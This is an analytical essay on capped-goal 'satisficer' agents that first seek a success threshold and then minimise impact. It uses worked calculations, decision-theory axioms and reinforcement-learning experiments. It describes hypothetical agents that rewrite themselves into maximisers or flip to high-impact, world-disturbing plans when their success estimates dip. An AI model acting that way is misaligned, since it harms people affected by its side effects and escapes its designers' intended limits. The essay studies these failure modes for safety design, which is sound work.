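# Agents with a capped goal: sudden changes of behaviour at the success threshold, and manipulation of the success estimate

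## The design: enough success first, then as little impact as possible

Several AI safety proposals try to make a powerful agent less dangerous by limiting how far it pursues its goal. In one family of these proposals, the agent first looks for plans that are likely enough to succeed, then chooses the one that disturbs the rest of the world least.

An agent of this kind needs a capped goal, which counts as fully met at a set level. If the goal is ten paperclips, an eleventh adds no value. The agent also needs a success estimate for each plan, which is its own estimated probability that the plan meets the capped goal, and a threshold, which is the success probability it treats as enough. Finally, it needs a number for each plan's impact, meaning the plan's side effects on the world, which it tries to keep low as its second aim.

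Impact is the hardest of these to define. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein looked for a general definition that would stop a powerful AI from changing the world extensively even if its goal was dangerous. There is still no agreed way to compute impact, and a bad measure could undo the whole design. But the two-step structure only requires that the agent can rank its plans by impact, and the sudden changes of behaviour at the success threshold would remain even if the measure were perfect.

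### What a satisficer leaves open

The economist Herbert Simon originated the idea of stopping at "good enough", which he called satisficing. Byron writes in *Satisficing and Maximizing* that Simon objected to the classic rules of rational choice because they demand calculations beyond any human being. A satisficer is content with any good-enough option, while a maximiser wants the best one. A maximiser with a goal about paperclips has a use for every resource it can reach. The appeal of satisficing in AI safety is mainly the hope that a satisficer would not, rather than any saving of effort.

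Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued against that hope in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), a short post on the forum LessWrong. The satisficer he describes only needs its expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) to reach a set level. If it values each paperclip at 1 and its target is 9, a 90% chance of ten paperclips is enough. But such an agent can easily hit its target by rewriting itself as a maximiser. A maximiser does at least as well on expected utility as a satisficer, so the rewrite is the easier route if it is simple and the satisficer's own strategy is complicated.

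If the satisficer's current plan already meets the success threshold, though, the rewrite is only one of many acceptable plans, and nothing in the design favours it.

A satisficer has a motive to rewrite itself as a maximiser when it would otherwise fall short of its target. A commenter, BruceyB, gave an example. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, enters a game show that opens with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she can take 9, or turn them down and get 10. As a satisficer she will take the 9, so before the toss her expectation is ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below target. As a maximiser she would hold out for the 10, which would raise her expectation to ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9 and meet the target, so she rewrites herself as one.

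Armstrong returned to the subject in *Defining a limited satisficer* (2015), arguing more broadly that the notion of a satisficer is underdefined. Telling an agent to reach a certain level doesn't require it to make the minimum effort or leave the world alone, though people picture a satisficer doing both. Armstrong concludes that a designer who wants those features has to define them and build them in. One commenter pointed out that if "make 10 paperclips" and "make 10 paperclips and kill all humans" are about equally easy, the agent may take whichever its search finds first.

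Another commenter under the same post proposed a natural fix, which is to have the agent consider its options in increasing order of effort and side effects. If the goal is to keep a room at the right brightness, adjusting the curtains comes very early, launching a satellite to block the sun comes much later, and destroying the sun comes so late that the agent will almost certainly never reach it. The commenter's rule is to minimise n(x) subject to u(x) > u₀, where u measures how desirable a solution is, u₀ is the level that counts as enough, and n measures effort and side effects. With the success estimate as u and impact as n, this is very nearly the design described at the start.

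### Capping the outcome or capping the required probability

A designer can limit an agent's goal in two ways, and only the second produces a threshold. The first is to cap the outcome, so that paperclips beyond the tenth add nothing, and have the agent maximise the expected value of the capped amount. The second is to cap the probability of success that the agent has to reach.

Suppose an agent can choose between two plans for making ten paperclips, each of which yields either all ten or none. One works with probability 0.96 and the other with probability 0.999. An agent that maximises the expected number of paperclips, capped at ten, scores the plans at 9.6 and 9.99 and takes the surer one. It would do the same for a far smaller gain, because an eleventh paperclip adds nothing to its score but a higher chance of getting ten still does. An agent that needs only a 0.95 probability of success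 finds both plans sufficient, so it can choose the one that does less damage.

The LessWrong post *Is there a trick to write a utility satisficer as a utility maximizer?* distinguishes a satisficer from a maximiser with capped utility by where the cap is applied. With utility U between 0 and 1 and a target of ½, an agent that maximises E[min(U, ½)] caps utility inside the expectation, so it is still a maximiser, only with a flatter utility function. The satisficer uses min(E[U], ½), which caps the expected utility instead.

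A commenter on Armstrong's 2011 post noticed that capping expected utility has a flaw of its own. An agent that maximises min(E[paperclips], 9) would accept a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, since the expectation is 10. The two-step agent avoids this by using both caps. It first reduces the outcome to whether there are ten paperclips, then requires only that the probability of this reach the threshold. The lottery fails because it has only a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of producing ten paperclips.

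Nick Bostrom considered both kinds of limit in *Superintelligence* (2014) and trusted neither. As John Danaher reports in his summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Bostrom objects to a capped output because a sensible agent never gives exactly zero probability to having failed, so it keeps making paperclips and checking them. Requiring only, say, a 95% probability of success removes that incentive, but Bostrom replies that nothing guarantees the agent will reach 95% in a way that humans would find natural. This is Armstrong's complaint about underdefinition again, which the second aim, low impact, is meant to address. Danaher also mentions in passing a worry that the agent may not estimate probabilities as we do. Low impact doesn't address that worry, because the agent applies its second aim only after using its success estimate to decide which plans qualify.

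### Two rules for the same idea

Write q(a) for the success estimate of plan a, I(a) for its impact and t for the threshold. The plan-selection rule then has two clauses:

- If at least one plan has q(a) ≥ t, choose the plan with the smallest I(a) among those that do.
- If no plan has q(a) ≥ t, choose the plan with the largest q(a).

The mode-switching rule applies to an agent that acts step by step and revises its view as it goes. Let qₙ be its estimate at step n that it will meet the capped goal, or already has:

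- While qₙ < t, take the action that maximises the chance of success.
- Once qₙ ≥ t, take the action that minimises impact.

Rules similar to the plan-selection and mode-switching rules appeared in the comments on *A Little Puzzle about Termination*, a 2013 LessWrong post about how a machine could ever stop checking its work. One commenter described an agent that takes any action whose probability of success exceeds p, picks at random if there are several (perhaps with a preference for doing nothing), and maximises the probability if there are none. The plan-selection rule is the same, except that it chooses by least impact instead of at random. Another commenter imagined a line in the agent's main loop that shuts it down as soon as the probability of success passes p. The mode-switching rule switches the agent to low-impact behaviour instead of shutting it down. The first commenter also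 pointed out that whenever the estimate is below p, the agent has a reason to turn itself into an optimiser. Sally has this problem, and so do agents following either rule, because of the clause for estimates below the threshold.

With plan selection, the agent compares the available plans and chooses the one with the least impact among those likely enough to succeed. An agent that switches modes instead checks a single number, its estimated chance of success, and changes its whole objective when that number crosses the threshold. Below the threshold, it pursues the greatest available chance of success, even where a modest extra effort would have been enough.

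The plan-selection rule also has a standard mathematical form, the lexicographic order, which ranks options as a dictionary ranks words. The second aim counts only between options that tie on the first. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents learning algorithms for agents that maximise one reward and then, subject to that, a second. A strict order doesn't work here because two plans almost never have exactly equal success estimates, so the agent would almost always take the surer plan and impact would hardly ever matter. Putting impact first doesn't work either if doing nothing has the lowest impact, because the agent would then do nothing.

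Thresholded lexicographic ordering (TLO) makes ties common by treating all values of the first objective above its threshold as equal. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) defines TLO with a threshold for every objective except the last, and the comparison clips each value at its threshold. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Czarnecki, 2018) traces the idea to Waltz's work on hierarchical optimisation criteria, which Gábor and colleagues later carried over to reinforcement learning. The paper applies TLO to a simulated car that puts safety ahead of its other objectives.

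For the agent with a capped goal, TLO ranks each plan by the pair

( min(q(a), t), −I(a) )

and compares the first entries before the second. Suppose some plans reach the threshold. Their first entries all equal t, every other plan has a smaller first entry, and so the contest is among the qualifying plans and the lowest impact wins. Suppose instead that no plan reaches it. Then clipping changes nothing, the first entry is just q(a), and the highest estimate wins. These are the two clauses of the plan-selection rule. (TLO adds one detail, in that it settles an exact tie for the highest estimate by impact.) Nowhere does the pair contain a rate of exchange between success and impact, which is why orders of this sort conflict with the continuity axiom of expected-utility theory.

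A designer can also set the requirement relative to the best available plan, letting the agent fall short of it by a fixed margin that Tercan and Prabhu call a slack. In their example of a journey, a threshold is "I need to get there in 30 minutes", while a slack accepts a trip up to 20% slower than the fastest possible. The agent still has a cut-off, but its position depends on the best plan. If the surest plan has a success estimate of 0.999 and the slack is 0.04, the cut-off is 0.959.

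### A running example

In an illustrative example, an agent has a success threshold of 0.95 and two plans. The quiet plan has a true success probability of 0.96 and an impact of 1. The aggressive plan has a true success probability of 0.999 and an impact of 1,000. If the agent knew these figures exactly, both plans would qualify and it would choose the quiet one.

Now let it estimate the quiet plan slightly wrongly, while its estimate for the aggressive plan stays at 0.999.

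| Success estimate for the quiet plan | Pair for the quiet plan | Pair for the aggressive plan | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.951 | (0.95, −1) | (0.95, −1,000) | quiet |
| 0.949 | (0.949, −1) | (0.95, −1,000) | aggressive |

When the quiet plan's success estimate is 0.951, the two plans tie on the first entry, so the agent chooses between them by impact. At 0.949, the aggressive plan wins by 0.001 on the first entry, and impact no longer counts. The agent would choose the aggressive plan even if its impact were a million instead of a thousand. The mode-switching rule gives the same result if the agent is already following the quiet plan, because the agent keeps its impact down at 0.951 and switches to maximising success at 0.949.

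A flip is a change between quiet and aggressive behaviour caused by an estimate crossing the threshold. Here the two estimates differ by 0.002, but the quiet plan is the same in both cases and would have worked 96% of the time, which is above the agent's threshold. Flipping to the aggressive plan raises the real chance of success by 3.9 percentage points and multiplies the impact by a thousand.

The satisficer that Armstrong describes informally in *Defining a limited satisficer* would behave differently in this case. It would accept not reaching its goal if it could not do so without upsetting the world, so at 0.949 it would presumably settle for the quiet plan or give up. His follow-up post later the same day, *Creating a satisficer*, also seems to reverse the priorities. A commenter there read the design as one that approaches the maximum of the goal while barely changing the expected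 value of something else. Under that design, unlike under the two-step rules, a low success estimate would not allow the agent to choose a high-impact plan. A commenter on the earlier post had already described a satisficer that does little while its threshold is secure but "would use everything it has" against a rival that threatens it. Armstrong answered that this was exactly the kind of behaviour he wanted to avoid.

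## Why behaviour jumps, and what sets the size of the jump

In the running example, a fall of 0.002 in one success estimate raises the agent's impact from 1 to 1,000. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser can also change its choice over a small difference, but a fixed loss always outweighs a small enough change in probability for it. This guarantee depends on the continuity axiom, one of the four axioms from which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived expected-utility theory in the 1940s. An agent with a capped goal and a threshold violates this axiom.

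### Where the agent breaks continuity

The axioms concern preferences over lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Completeness requires that the agent can compare any two lotteries, transitivity rules out circular preferences, and independence requires that mixing the same third lottery into two options doesn't change how the agent ranks them. Continuity, as Johan Gustafsson defines it in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), applies when an agent prefers A to B and B to C. It requires that the agent prefer a gamble between A and C to B at some probability of A below 1, and prefer B to the gamble at some probability of A above 0.

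Gustafsson's example of a violation is someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one candy bar to sudden death, but would not accept any risk of death, however small, to get the second bar.

An agent with a threshold of 0.95 can have preferences of the same shape. Take three options:

- A succeeds with probability 0.95 and has an impact of 0.
- B succeeds with probability 0.95 and has an impact of 10.
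- C is certain to fail, and also has an impact of 0.

The agent prefers A to B because both reach the threshold and A has less impact. It also prefers B to C. A gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise succeeds with probability 0.95p, which is below the 0.95 threshold whenever p is less than 1, so the agent ranks the gamble below B. If the chance of C is one in a million, the success probability is 0.94999905, and the agent still prefers B with its ten units of impact. It would prefer B even if B's impact were a million units.

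If A's success probability is 0.96 instead, the violation disappears. A 1% chance of C brings the gamble down to 0.9504, which is still enough, so the gamble beats B. A 2% chance brings it down to 0.9408, and B wins. Both probabilities that the axiom asks for therefore exist. Under the plan-selection rule, continuity in Gustafsson's form fails only when A's success probability is exactly at the threshold. (TLO, which also settles exact ties below the threshold by impact, has the same trouble at those ties. If A and B both succeed with probability 0.5, any mixture of A with C falls below 0.5 and loses to B.)

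Few plans will have a success probability of exactly 0.95, but the ranking still jumps when A is safely above the threshold, only at a different value of p. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) uses a more demanding form of the axiom, which requires a break-even point, meaning a probability at which the agent is indifferent between B and the gamble on A and C. With A at 0.96 there is no such point. The gamble beats B by ten units of impact when p is at least 0.95/0.96, or about 0.9896, and loses to B at any lower p.

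Decision theorists can usually ignore the difference, because either form of continuity gives the same theorem when the other three axioms hold. Here it matters, because the threshold makes the agent violate independence as well. Gustafsson's form correctly identifies the extreme case, where any loss of probability changes the ranking, but it is too weak to test whether an agent's behaviour is smooth. The quiet plan in the running example has a true success probability of 0.96 and passes the test, yet the agent still changes its choice if it estimates that probability at 0.949.

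Bowling and colleagues found the same kind of failure in constrained Markov decision processes. In a Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step decisions, an agent in some state takes an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the state and the action. In the constrained version, the agent maximises one expected reward while keeping others within set limits. In their example, the expected total of a second reward must not be negative. Mixing in any amount of an option that breaks this limit makes the mixture unacceptable, so no break-even point exists.

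Gustafsson argues that an agent that violates continuity is irrational, though he admits that his argument is only "almost" a money pump (a series of trades in which someone ends up paying for something they could have kept for free). Suppose the agent holds A together with a tiny chance of C, and a trader offers to remove that chance for a fixed price. The agent pays the same price whether the chance is one in a thousand or one in a trillion. Unlike the victim of a real money pump, it gets something in return, however little. Gustafsson concedes that a rule against such trades may be less plausible than a rule against paying for nothing, but he still finds it compelling. For AI safety, whether the agent is irrational matters less than how its choices affect everyone else. In the example above, the agent would accept any amount of impact on the rest of the world to remove a one-in-a-trillion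 chance of C.

### Utilities with more than one level

The mathematician Melvin Hausner showed in the 1950s that if an agent's preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, each lottery has an expected utility even without continuity. That utility is a vector, and the agent compares vectors lexicographically. If the preferences also satisfy continuity, a single number is enough to represent each lottery's utility.

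Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1989), in *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty*, sketch a proof that explains where the levels come from. Treat each lottery as a point in space, so that every preference is a direction from a worse point to a better one. It is possible to draw a flat surface such that no preferred direction points to its wrong side, and movement away from the surface on the good side then serves as the first utility. Some preferred directions may run along the surface, though. These are preferences between lotteries that tie on the first utility, so a second surface, drawn within the first, has to separate them. Each step uses up a dimension, and with n possible outcomes the process ends after at most n − 1 levels. (With infinitely many outcomes it may need infinitely many levels, unless a further axiom rules that out.)

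The economist John Chipman had already used such preferences, Blume and colleagues report, to describe investors who first minimise the probability of ruin and consider expected wealth only between gambles with equal probabilities of ruin. He also described people who first maximise the probability of reaching a target level of wealth, and then maximise expected utility among the gambles that tie. He offered this second pattern as an explanation of why the same person may buy both insurance and lottery tickets. If the target is ten paperclips instead of a level of wealth, and the second utility is low impact, this is an agent with a capped goal and a strict lexicographic order.

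Hausner's theorem does not cover an agent with a threshold, however. His utilities are linear, so the utility of a half-and-half gamble is the average of the utilities of its two parts. Clipping the success probability q to min(q, 0.95) breaks this property. For example, a half-and-half gamble between a plan that is certain to succeed and one that succeeds 90% of the time has a success probability of 0.95, which clipping leaves unchanged. The clipped values of the two plans are 0.95 and 0.90, which average 0.925. The agent's ranking can still be written as a lexicographic order over pairs of numbers, as in TLO, but those pairs are no longer expected utilities.

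Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, extended Hausner's theorem to Markov decision processes. They add an axiom of memorylessness: past events do not affect the agent's preferences about what happens next, except that some events end the matter, after which nothing makes a difference. The utility of an event e followed by a history τ then has the form

u(e·τ) = r(e) + Γ(e) u(τ)

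where r(e) is a vector of rewards and Γ(e) is a matrix that plays the part of a discount factor. The matrix has only zeros above its diagonal, so the score on a higher aim can affect the score on a lower one but never the reverse.

Shakerinava and colleagues also work out the simplest case in which a single number can't represent an agent's preferences. Suppose one outcome is so bad that any chance of it, however small, makes a lottery worse than every lottery without it. They have unsafe outcomes in mind. The utilities then have exactly two levels, the probability of avoiding that outcome and the expected utility when the agent does avoid it. If failure at a capped goal is treated as the infinitely bad outcome, the agent maximises its chance of success and counts impact only as a tiebreaker. But all failures are equally bad in this model, so the agent would ignore any damage it did when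 it failed. A designer who wants impact to count in those cases too has to use the more general form of the theorem.

Like ordinary reward maximisers, agents with a strict order of this kind always have a fixed policy, with no randomness, that is optimal from every starting state, provided a mild condition on discounting holds. In constrained Markov decision processes, the best policy may have to randomise and may depend on where the agent starts. Shakerinava and colleagues trace the difference to independence, which the constrained version violates along with continuity.

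An agent with a threshold faces the constrained version of the problem whenever at least one plan meets the threshold. Tercan and Prabhu note that when an agent can satisfy all its constraints at once, their order of importance stops mattering. The agent then has a single objective and a limit. Here, it minimises impact while keeping the success estimate at or above 0.95.

### The gap between plans

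None of this determines how large a jump will be. In the example with A, B and C, continuity fails in the same way whether B's impact is 0.001 or a million, because the axiom concerns how the agent ranks its options. The damage depends on which options the agent has.

Under the plan-selection rule, the size of the jump is the gap in impact between the quiet plan and the next plan that qualifies. In the running example, that gap is 1,000 − 1 = 999. Adding a third plan that succeeds with probability 0.97 and has an impact of 3 would make the jump smaller. If the agent estimated the quiet plan's probability of success at 0.949 and the other plans' correctly, it would switch to the third plan, and impact would rise by only 2. With enough plans in between, each slightly more likely to succeed and slightly more harmful than the last, the change can be gradual.

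The intermediate plans help only while their own estimates stay above the threshold. Suppose the agent underestimates all three plans by 0.03. It then gives the quiet plan a success probability of 0.93 and the third plan 0.94, so both fall below the threshold and only the aggressive plan, at 0.969, remains. An error that affects every plan, such as too much pessimism about the agent's own sensors, can move the agent past several plans at once.

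A jump in behaviour also requires a surer plan to switch to. If the quiet plan already has the highest success estimate, the agent keeps it even after the estimate falls below the threshold, because its rule in that case is to pick the plan with the highest estimate. The agent becomes aggressive only if an aggressive plan looks more likely to work.

Under the mode-switching rule, once the estimate falls below 0.95, the agent takes whatever action maximises its chance of success. It therefore skips the plan with an impact of 3 and chooses the one with an impact of 1,000. Adding more plans with intermediate impacts would not make the jump smaller.

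Behaviour can also change suddenly without a threshold. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical analysis of how rewards determine the behaviour of language models, proves that if two actions are both optimal under some reward function, an arbitrarily small change to the rewards can make either of them the only optimal one. An ordinary maximiser can therefore switch abruptly between two very different actions.

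But when an ordinary maximiser switches between two actions, it rates them almost equally. If one has much more impact, the agent must also expect enough benefit from it to compensate. An agent with a threshold doesn't make this comparison. Once its success estimate for the quiet plan falls below 0.95, it switches to a surer plan, even though that plan has 999 more units of impact.

### A continuous range of plans

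A simple calculation shows how far a gradual change can go. The figures are an illustration, and the formula is an assumption chosen because it is easy to work with. Suppose that for every probability p below 1 the agent has a plan that succeeds with probability p, and that the plan's impact is

impact = 1/(1 − p)

If a plan with success probability p has an impact of 1/(1 − p), halving the chance of failure doubles the impact. With a threshold of 0.95 and correct estimates, the agent picks the plan with p = 0.95, which has an impact of 1/0.05 = 20.

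Suppose every success estimate is too low by the same amount e. A plan qualifies only if p − e ≥ 0.95, so the agent needs a true success probability of 0.95 + e, and its impact is 1/(0.05 − e).

| How much too low every estimate is | True success probability needed | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 0.96 | 25 |
| 0.025 | 0.975 | 40 |
| 0.04 | 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.049 | 0.999 | 1,000 |
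| 0.05 | no plan qualifies | no limit |

The first five rows show no jump. An error of 0.01 adds 5 units of impact, which a designer might accept. But under the same formula, impact increases tenfold as the error goes from 0.04 to 0.049, and at 0.05 the agent would need a plan that is certain to succeed. No plan is certain, so the agent falls back on choosing the plan with the highest estimated chance of success. There is no such plan either, because for every plan there is a surer one with more impact. A real agent would presumably keep moving to surer plans until it ran out of resources or could not think of another.

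An underestimate of the success probability raises impact by more than an equal overestimate lowers it. If every estimate is 0.04 too high, the agent settles for a true success probability of 0.91 and an impact of about 11, which is about 9 less than with accurate estimates. If every estimate is 0.04 too low, impact rises by 80.

The room for error is the difference between the threshold and the success probability of the plan most likely to succeed. If the threshold is 0.95 and plans can come arbitrarily close to certainty, the room for error is 0.05. Raising the threshold to 0.99 to make the agent more reliable reduces the room for error to 0.01, and the agent then starts from an impact of 100 even when its estimates are correct.

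How steeply impact rises before that point depends on the assumed formula. If impact grew only with the logarithm of 1/(1 − p), it would be about 3.0 at a success probability of 0.95, 4.6 at 0.99 and 6.9 at 0.999, so even an error of 0.049 would little more than double it. Impact would still grow without limit as the error approached 0.05, where no plan would qualify. It would be limited if the available plans had a maximum success probability below 1. If the surest plan succeeds with probability 0.999, for example, the agent's impact under the original formula cannot exceed 1,000.

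The mode-switching rule gives a worse result with the same range of plans. If an agent's estimate slips to 0.949 while it is following a plan, just below the threshold of 0.95, it starts maximising its chance of success rather than looking for a plan that would restore the missing 0.001. If the range has no surest plan, the agent has no stopping point until its estimate is back at the threshold.

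An error shared by all the estimates has a different effect when the cut-off is set by a slack, a fixed margin below the best available plan. The selection rule in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) uses such a margin for every aim except the last.

In the range of plans above, the surest plan has a success probability of 0.999 and the slack is 0.049, so with correct estimates the cut-off is 0.95 and the impact is 20. If every estimate is 0.04 too low, the best estimate is 0.959 and the cut-off falls to 0.91. The agent still chooses the plan with a true success probability of 0.95 and an impact of 20, because the estimates and the cut-off have fallen by the same amount. An error about a single plan doesn't cancel out, so an agent with only a few plans to choose from can still reject a good low-impact plan and jump to the next.

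### Why the agent settles at the edge

The violation of continuity is most extreme when any loss of probability, however small, reverses the ranking. This requires a plan whose success probability is exactly at the threshold. Such a plan would be rare if plans were scattered at random, but an agent that minimises impact tends to produce one.

Suppose more certain plans have more impact, as in the range of plans above. For any plan with a success estimate above 0.95, there is a slightly less certain plan that still qualifies and has slightly less impact, so the agent prefers it. The same reasoning applies to that plan, and to the next, until the estimate is exactly 0.95. The agent gains nothing from success probability beyond the threshold, so it gives up the surplus to reduce its impact. With a short list of plans, the agent may not reach the threshold exactly, but it still takes the least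 certain plan that qualifies. In the running example, this is the quiet plan, which exceeds the threshold by 0.01. An agent that could also choose between plans at random would lose even this margin, because following the quiet plan about 99% of the time and otherwise doing nothing would succeed with probability 0.95 and have slightly less impact.

Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate the same tendency with a route-planning problem in which part of the map is unsafe. An agent that puts safety strictly first goes around the unsafe region. If the agent instead minimises path length subject to a limit on how much of the path may be unsafe, it uses the unsafe distance it is allowed and cuts through the region whenever the limit is above zero. Similarly, a capped-goal agent uses the 5% chance of failure its designer tolerates to lower its impact. Safe reinforcement learning, which trains agents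 to earn rewards within a cost limit, has a matching lemma.

The designer asked for this trade, and while the estimates are correct, it keeps impact as low as the required success probability allows. But the more the agent reduces its impact, the smaller the error needed to make it abandon its plan, and an agent with a success probability of exactly 0.95 has no margin for error.

The argument fails when the agent can become more certain of success without adding impact. If it can order ten paperclips from a shop with a 0.99 chance of success and an impact of 0.5, there may be no less certain plan with a lower impact. The agent then stays 0.04 above a threshold of 0.95, although nobody designed a margin, and an error of 0.03 in its estimate changes nothing. Many everyday tasks may be like this until the easy ways of improving the odds run out, after which further improvement requires much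 more impact. Whether the agent ends up at the edge depends on whether that point is above or below the threshold, and the designer who sets the threshold may not know which it is.

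## How estimation error causes flips: calculations and experiments

An agent rarely knows a plan's exact probability of success, so it has to estimate it, for example by simulating the plan many times and counting how often it works. The count depends partly on chance, so a plan that meets the success threshold can appear to fall short, or the reverse. Ordinary sampling error is enough to flip the agent's decision when the true probability is close to the threshold, but not when it is far away.

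### The chance of a flip in a single check

Let q be a plan's true success probability, t the threshold, and n the number of independent simulated runs. The share of runs that succeed has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of

s = √( q(1 − q) / n )

With many runs, the errors roughly follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, so the chance that the estimate falls below the threshold is

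P(estimate < t) = Φ( (t − q) / s )

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x. The chance depends only on how many standard errors separate the plan from the threshold. It is the chance of a flip whenever a surer, aggressive plan is available and no other quiet plan qualifies.

The quiet plan in the running example has a true success probability of 0.96. With 400 simulated runs, the standard error is √(0.96 × 0.04 / 400), or about 0.0098. The plan is 0.01 above the threshold, which is 1.02 standard errors, and Φ(−1.02) is about 0.15. So about 15% of the time, an agent with a perfectly accurate simulator would reject a plan that meets its requirement. (An exact count with the binomial distribution gives about 13%.)

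To bring the chance down to 1%, the plan has to be 2.33 standard errors above the threshold. Solving for the number of runs gives

n = 2.33² × q(1 − q) / (q − t)²

which for the quiet plan is about 2,080. Because the margin q − t is squared, a plan half as far from the threshold needs roughly four times as many runs.

| True success probability | Chance of an estimate below 0.95 with 400 runs | Runs needed to reduce the chance to 1% |
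|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 1% | 390 |
| 0.96 | 15% | 2,080 |
| 0.955 | 31% | 9,300 |
| 0.951 | 46% | 252,000 |
| 0.95 | 50% | no number is enough |

An agent that gives up surplus success probability to reduce its impact moves down this table. If it ends up with a plan whose true success probability is exactly 0.95, its estimate is about as likely to fall below the threshold as above it, however many simulations it runs.

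More runs don't help if the simulator is biased. Suppose the quiet plan succeeds 94% of the time in the simulator, when its true rate is 96%. The estimate then falls below 0.95 about 80% of the time with 400 runs, and about 97% of the time with 2,080 runs. The extra runs reduce the sampling error that sometimes kept the estimate from falling below 0.95.

### Repeated checks

An agent that follows the mode-switching rule keeps checking its success estimate, so a small chance of error at each check adds up. If it checks the quiet plan 100 times, with 400 fresh runs each time, the chance that no estimate falls below the threshold is 0.846¹⁰⁰, which is less than one in ten million. On average, the first false alarm comes at the sixth or seventh check. Even with 2,080 runs per check, which lowers the chance of error to 1% each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 checks is 63%.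 Keeping that overall chance to 1% takes about 5,300 runs per check.

If the agent can undo whatever it does while aggressive, it will probably return to quiet behaviour at the next check, and it spends about 15% of its time in the wrong mode. If the aggressive behaviour starts with something irreversible, one false alarm is enough, and the 99 correct checks make no difference. (Hysteresis, which sets a lower threshold for resuming pursuit, would make false alarms rarer.)

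Much of this risk comes from discarding earlier simulations. Suppose the agent keeps them and adds 400 new ones at each check. After 100 checks it has 40,000 runs and a standard error of about 0.001, which makes a false alarm practically impossible. Nearly all the risk is in the first few checks, when the agent has few runs. With pooling, the chance that the estimate is ever below 0.95 at a check is about 19%, however long the agent continues, whereas it is almost certain to happen eventually if the agent starts afresh each time. But pooling is only safe while the true probability stays the same, because an agent that gives its old runs full weight will be slow to notice that its plan has stopped working.

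### Plans that only look good enough

Random error can also make an inadequate plan appear to qualify. Suppose the agent considers 100 quiet plans, all with a true success probability of 0.93, and tests each with 400 runs. The standard error is now about 0.0128, and each plan has a 5.9% chance of an estimate of 0.95 or more. The chance that at least one of the 100 appears to qualify is

1 − (1 − 0.059)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.998

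On average about six of them do. The agent picks the one with the least impact and believes it has met its requirement, although the plan fails 7% of the time and the requirement permits only 5%.

A difference of two percentage points may not matter much, but a wider search can find worse plans. A plan that works 90% of the time has only about a 0.02% chance of passing the same test, but if the agent tests 10,000 such plans, the chance that at least one passes is about 88%. An agent that is better at inventing quiet plans therefore has more chances to find one that passes its simulations only by luck.

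Having many quiet plans also protects against false alarms. An agent using the plan-selection rule turns aggressive only if every quiet plan appears to fall short. If it has ten quiet plans that each truly succeed 96% of the time, and it tests them independently, the chance that all ten estimates fall below 0.95 is less than one in a hundred million. So random error mostly makes an agent with many quiet plans too easily satisfied, while an agent with only one or two is more likely to turn aggressive unnecessarily. This protection requires independent errors, and it doesn't help an agent that follows the mode-switching rule, because that agent doesn't look for another quiet plan.

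### Space Traders

In *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments*, Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2024) tested a learning agent with a success threshold on a task called Space Traders. A ship flies from planet A to planet B with a shipment and returns with the payment. For each leg, the agent chooses between an indirect route, which is slow but always works; a direct route, which is faster and works 90% of the time; and a teleporter, which takes no time and works 85% of the time. With three choices on each of two legs, there are nine possible policies, few enough for the researchers to list them all.

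The agent uses TLO with a success threshold of 0.88. Its second aim is to minimise time rather than impact. The best policy is to fly out directly and return indirectly, which succeeds with probability 0.90 and takes 14.5 units of time on average. Flying out indirectly and returning directly is equally reliable but takes 19.9 units. Taking the indirect route both ways always succeeds and takes 22.

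The agent has to learn these figures by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how well each action will turn out and updates the estimate after each experience. With ordinary Q-learning, the agent found the best policy in only 1 of 20 training runs. Seventeen runs ended on a slower policy that met the threshold, and two ended on a policy that fell short of it, with a success probability of 0.85.

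Part of the trouble was noise from the agent's constant learning rate of 0.01. Each new outcome moved the estimate 1% of the way towards that outcome, so the estimate never settled. It behaved roughly like an average over the last 200 outcomes, however many came before. Ding and colleagues repeated the experiment with a learning rate that fell gradually to zero, which lets the estimates settle much as pooling does. All 20 runs then ended on the same wrong policy, which was to fly out indirectly and return directly.

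This happens because the agent makes its second decision using only local information. When it reaches planet B, it compares the routes home as though the outward trip had carried no risk. The direct route succeeds 90% of the time, which exceeds the 0.88 threshold, and it is faster than the indirect one, so the agent takes it. But if the agent also flew out directly, the round trip succeeds only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, which is below the threshold. Trips that failed on the way out never reach planet B, so the agent can't take them into account there. At planet A, it learns that it will always return directly, so only the indirect outward route meets the threshold.

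Ding and colleagues tried three changes to deal with the local decisions. They redesigned the reward so that a failed trip scored −1 instead of 0, which gives an agent arriving at planet B information about how much risk it took to get there. They also wrote an algorithm that keeps statistics about all trips, including those that never reached the planet. Finally, they had the agent choose one of the nine complete policies before setting off and stick to it, which removes local decisions.

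| Method | Learning rate | Runs ending on the best policy | On a slower policy that meets the threshold | On a policy below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | constant | 1 | 17 | 2 |
| Original | decaying | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Redesigned reward | constant | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Redesigned reward | decaying | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Statistics on all trips | constant | 15 | 0 | 5 |
| Statistics on all trips | decaying | 20 | 0 | 0 |
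| Choice of a complete policy | constant | 14 | 3 | 3 |
| Choice of a complete policy | decaying | 20 | 0 | 0 |

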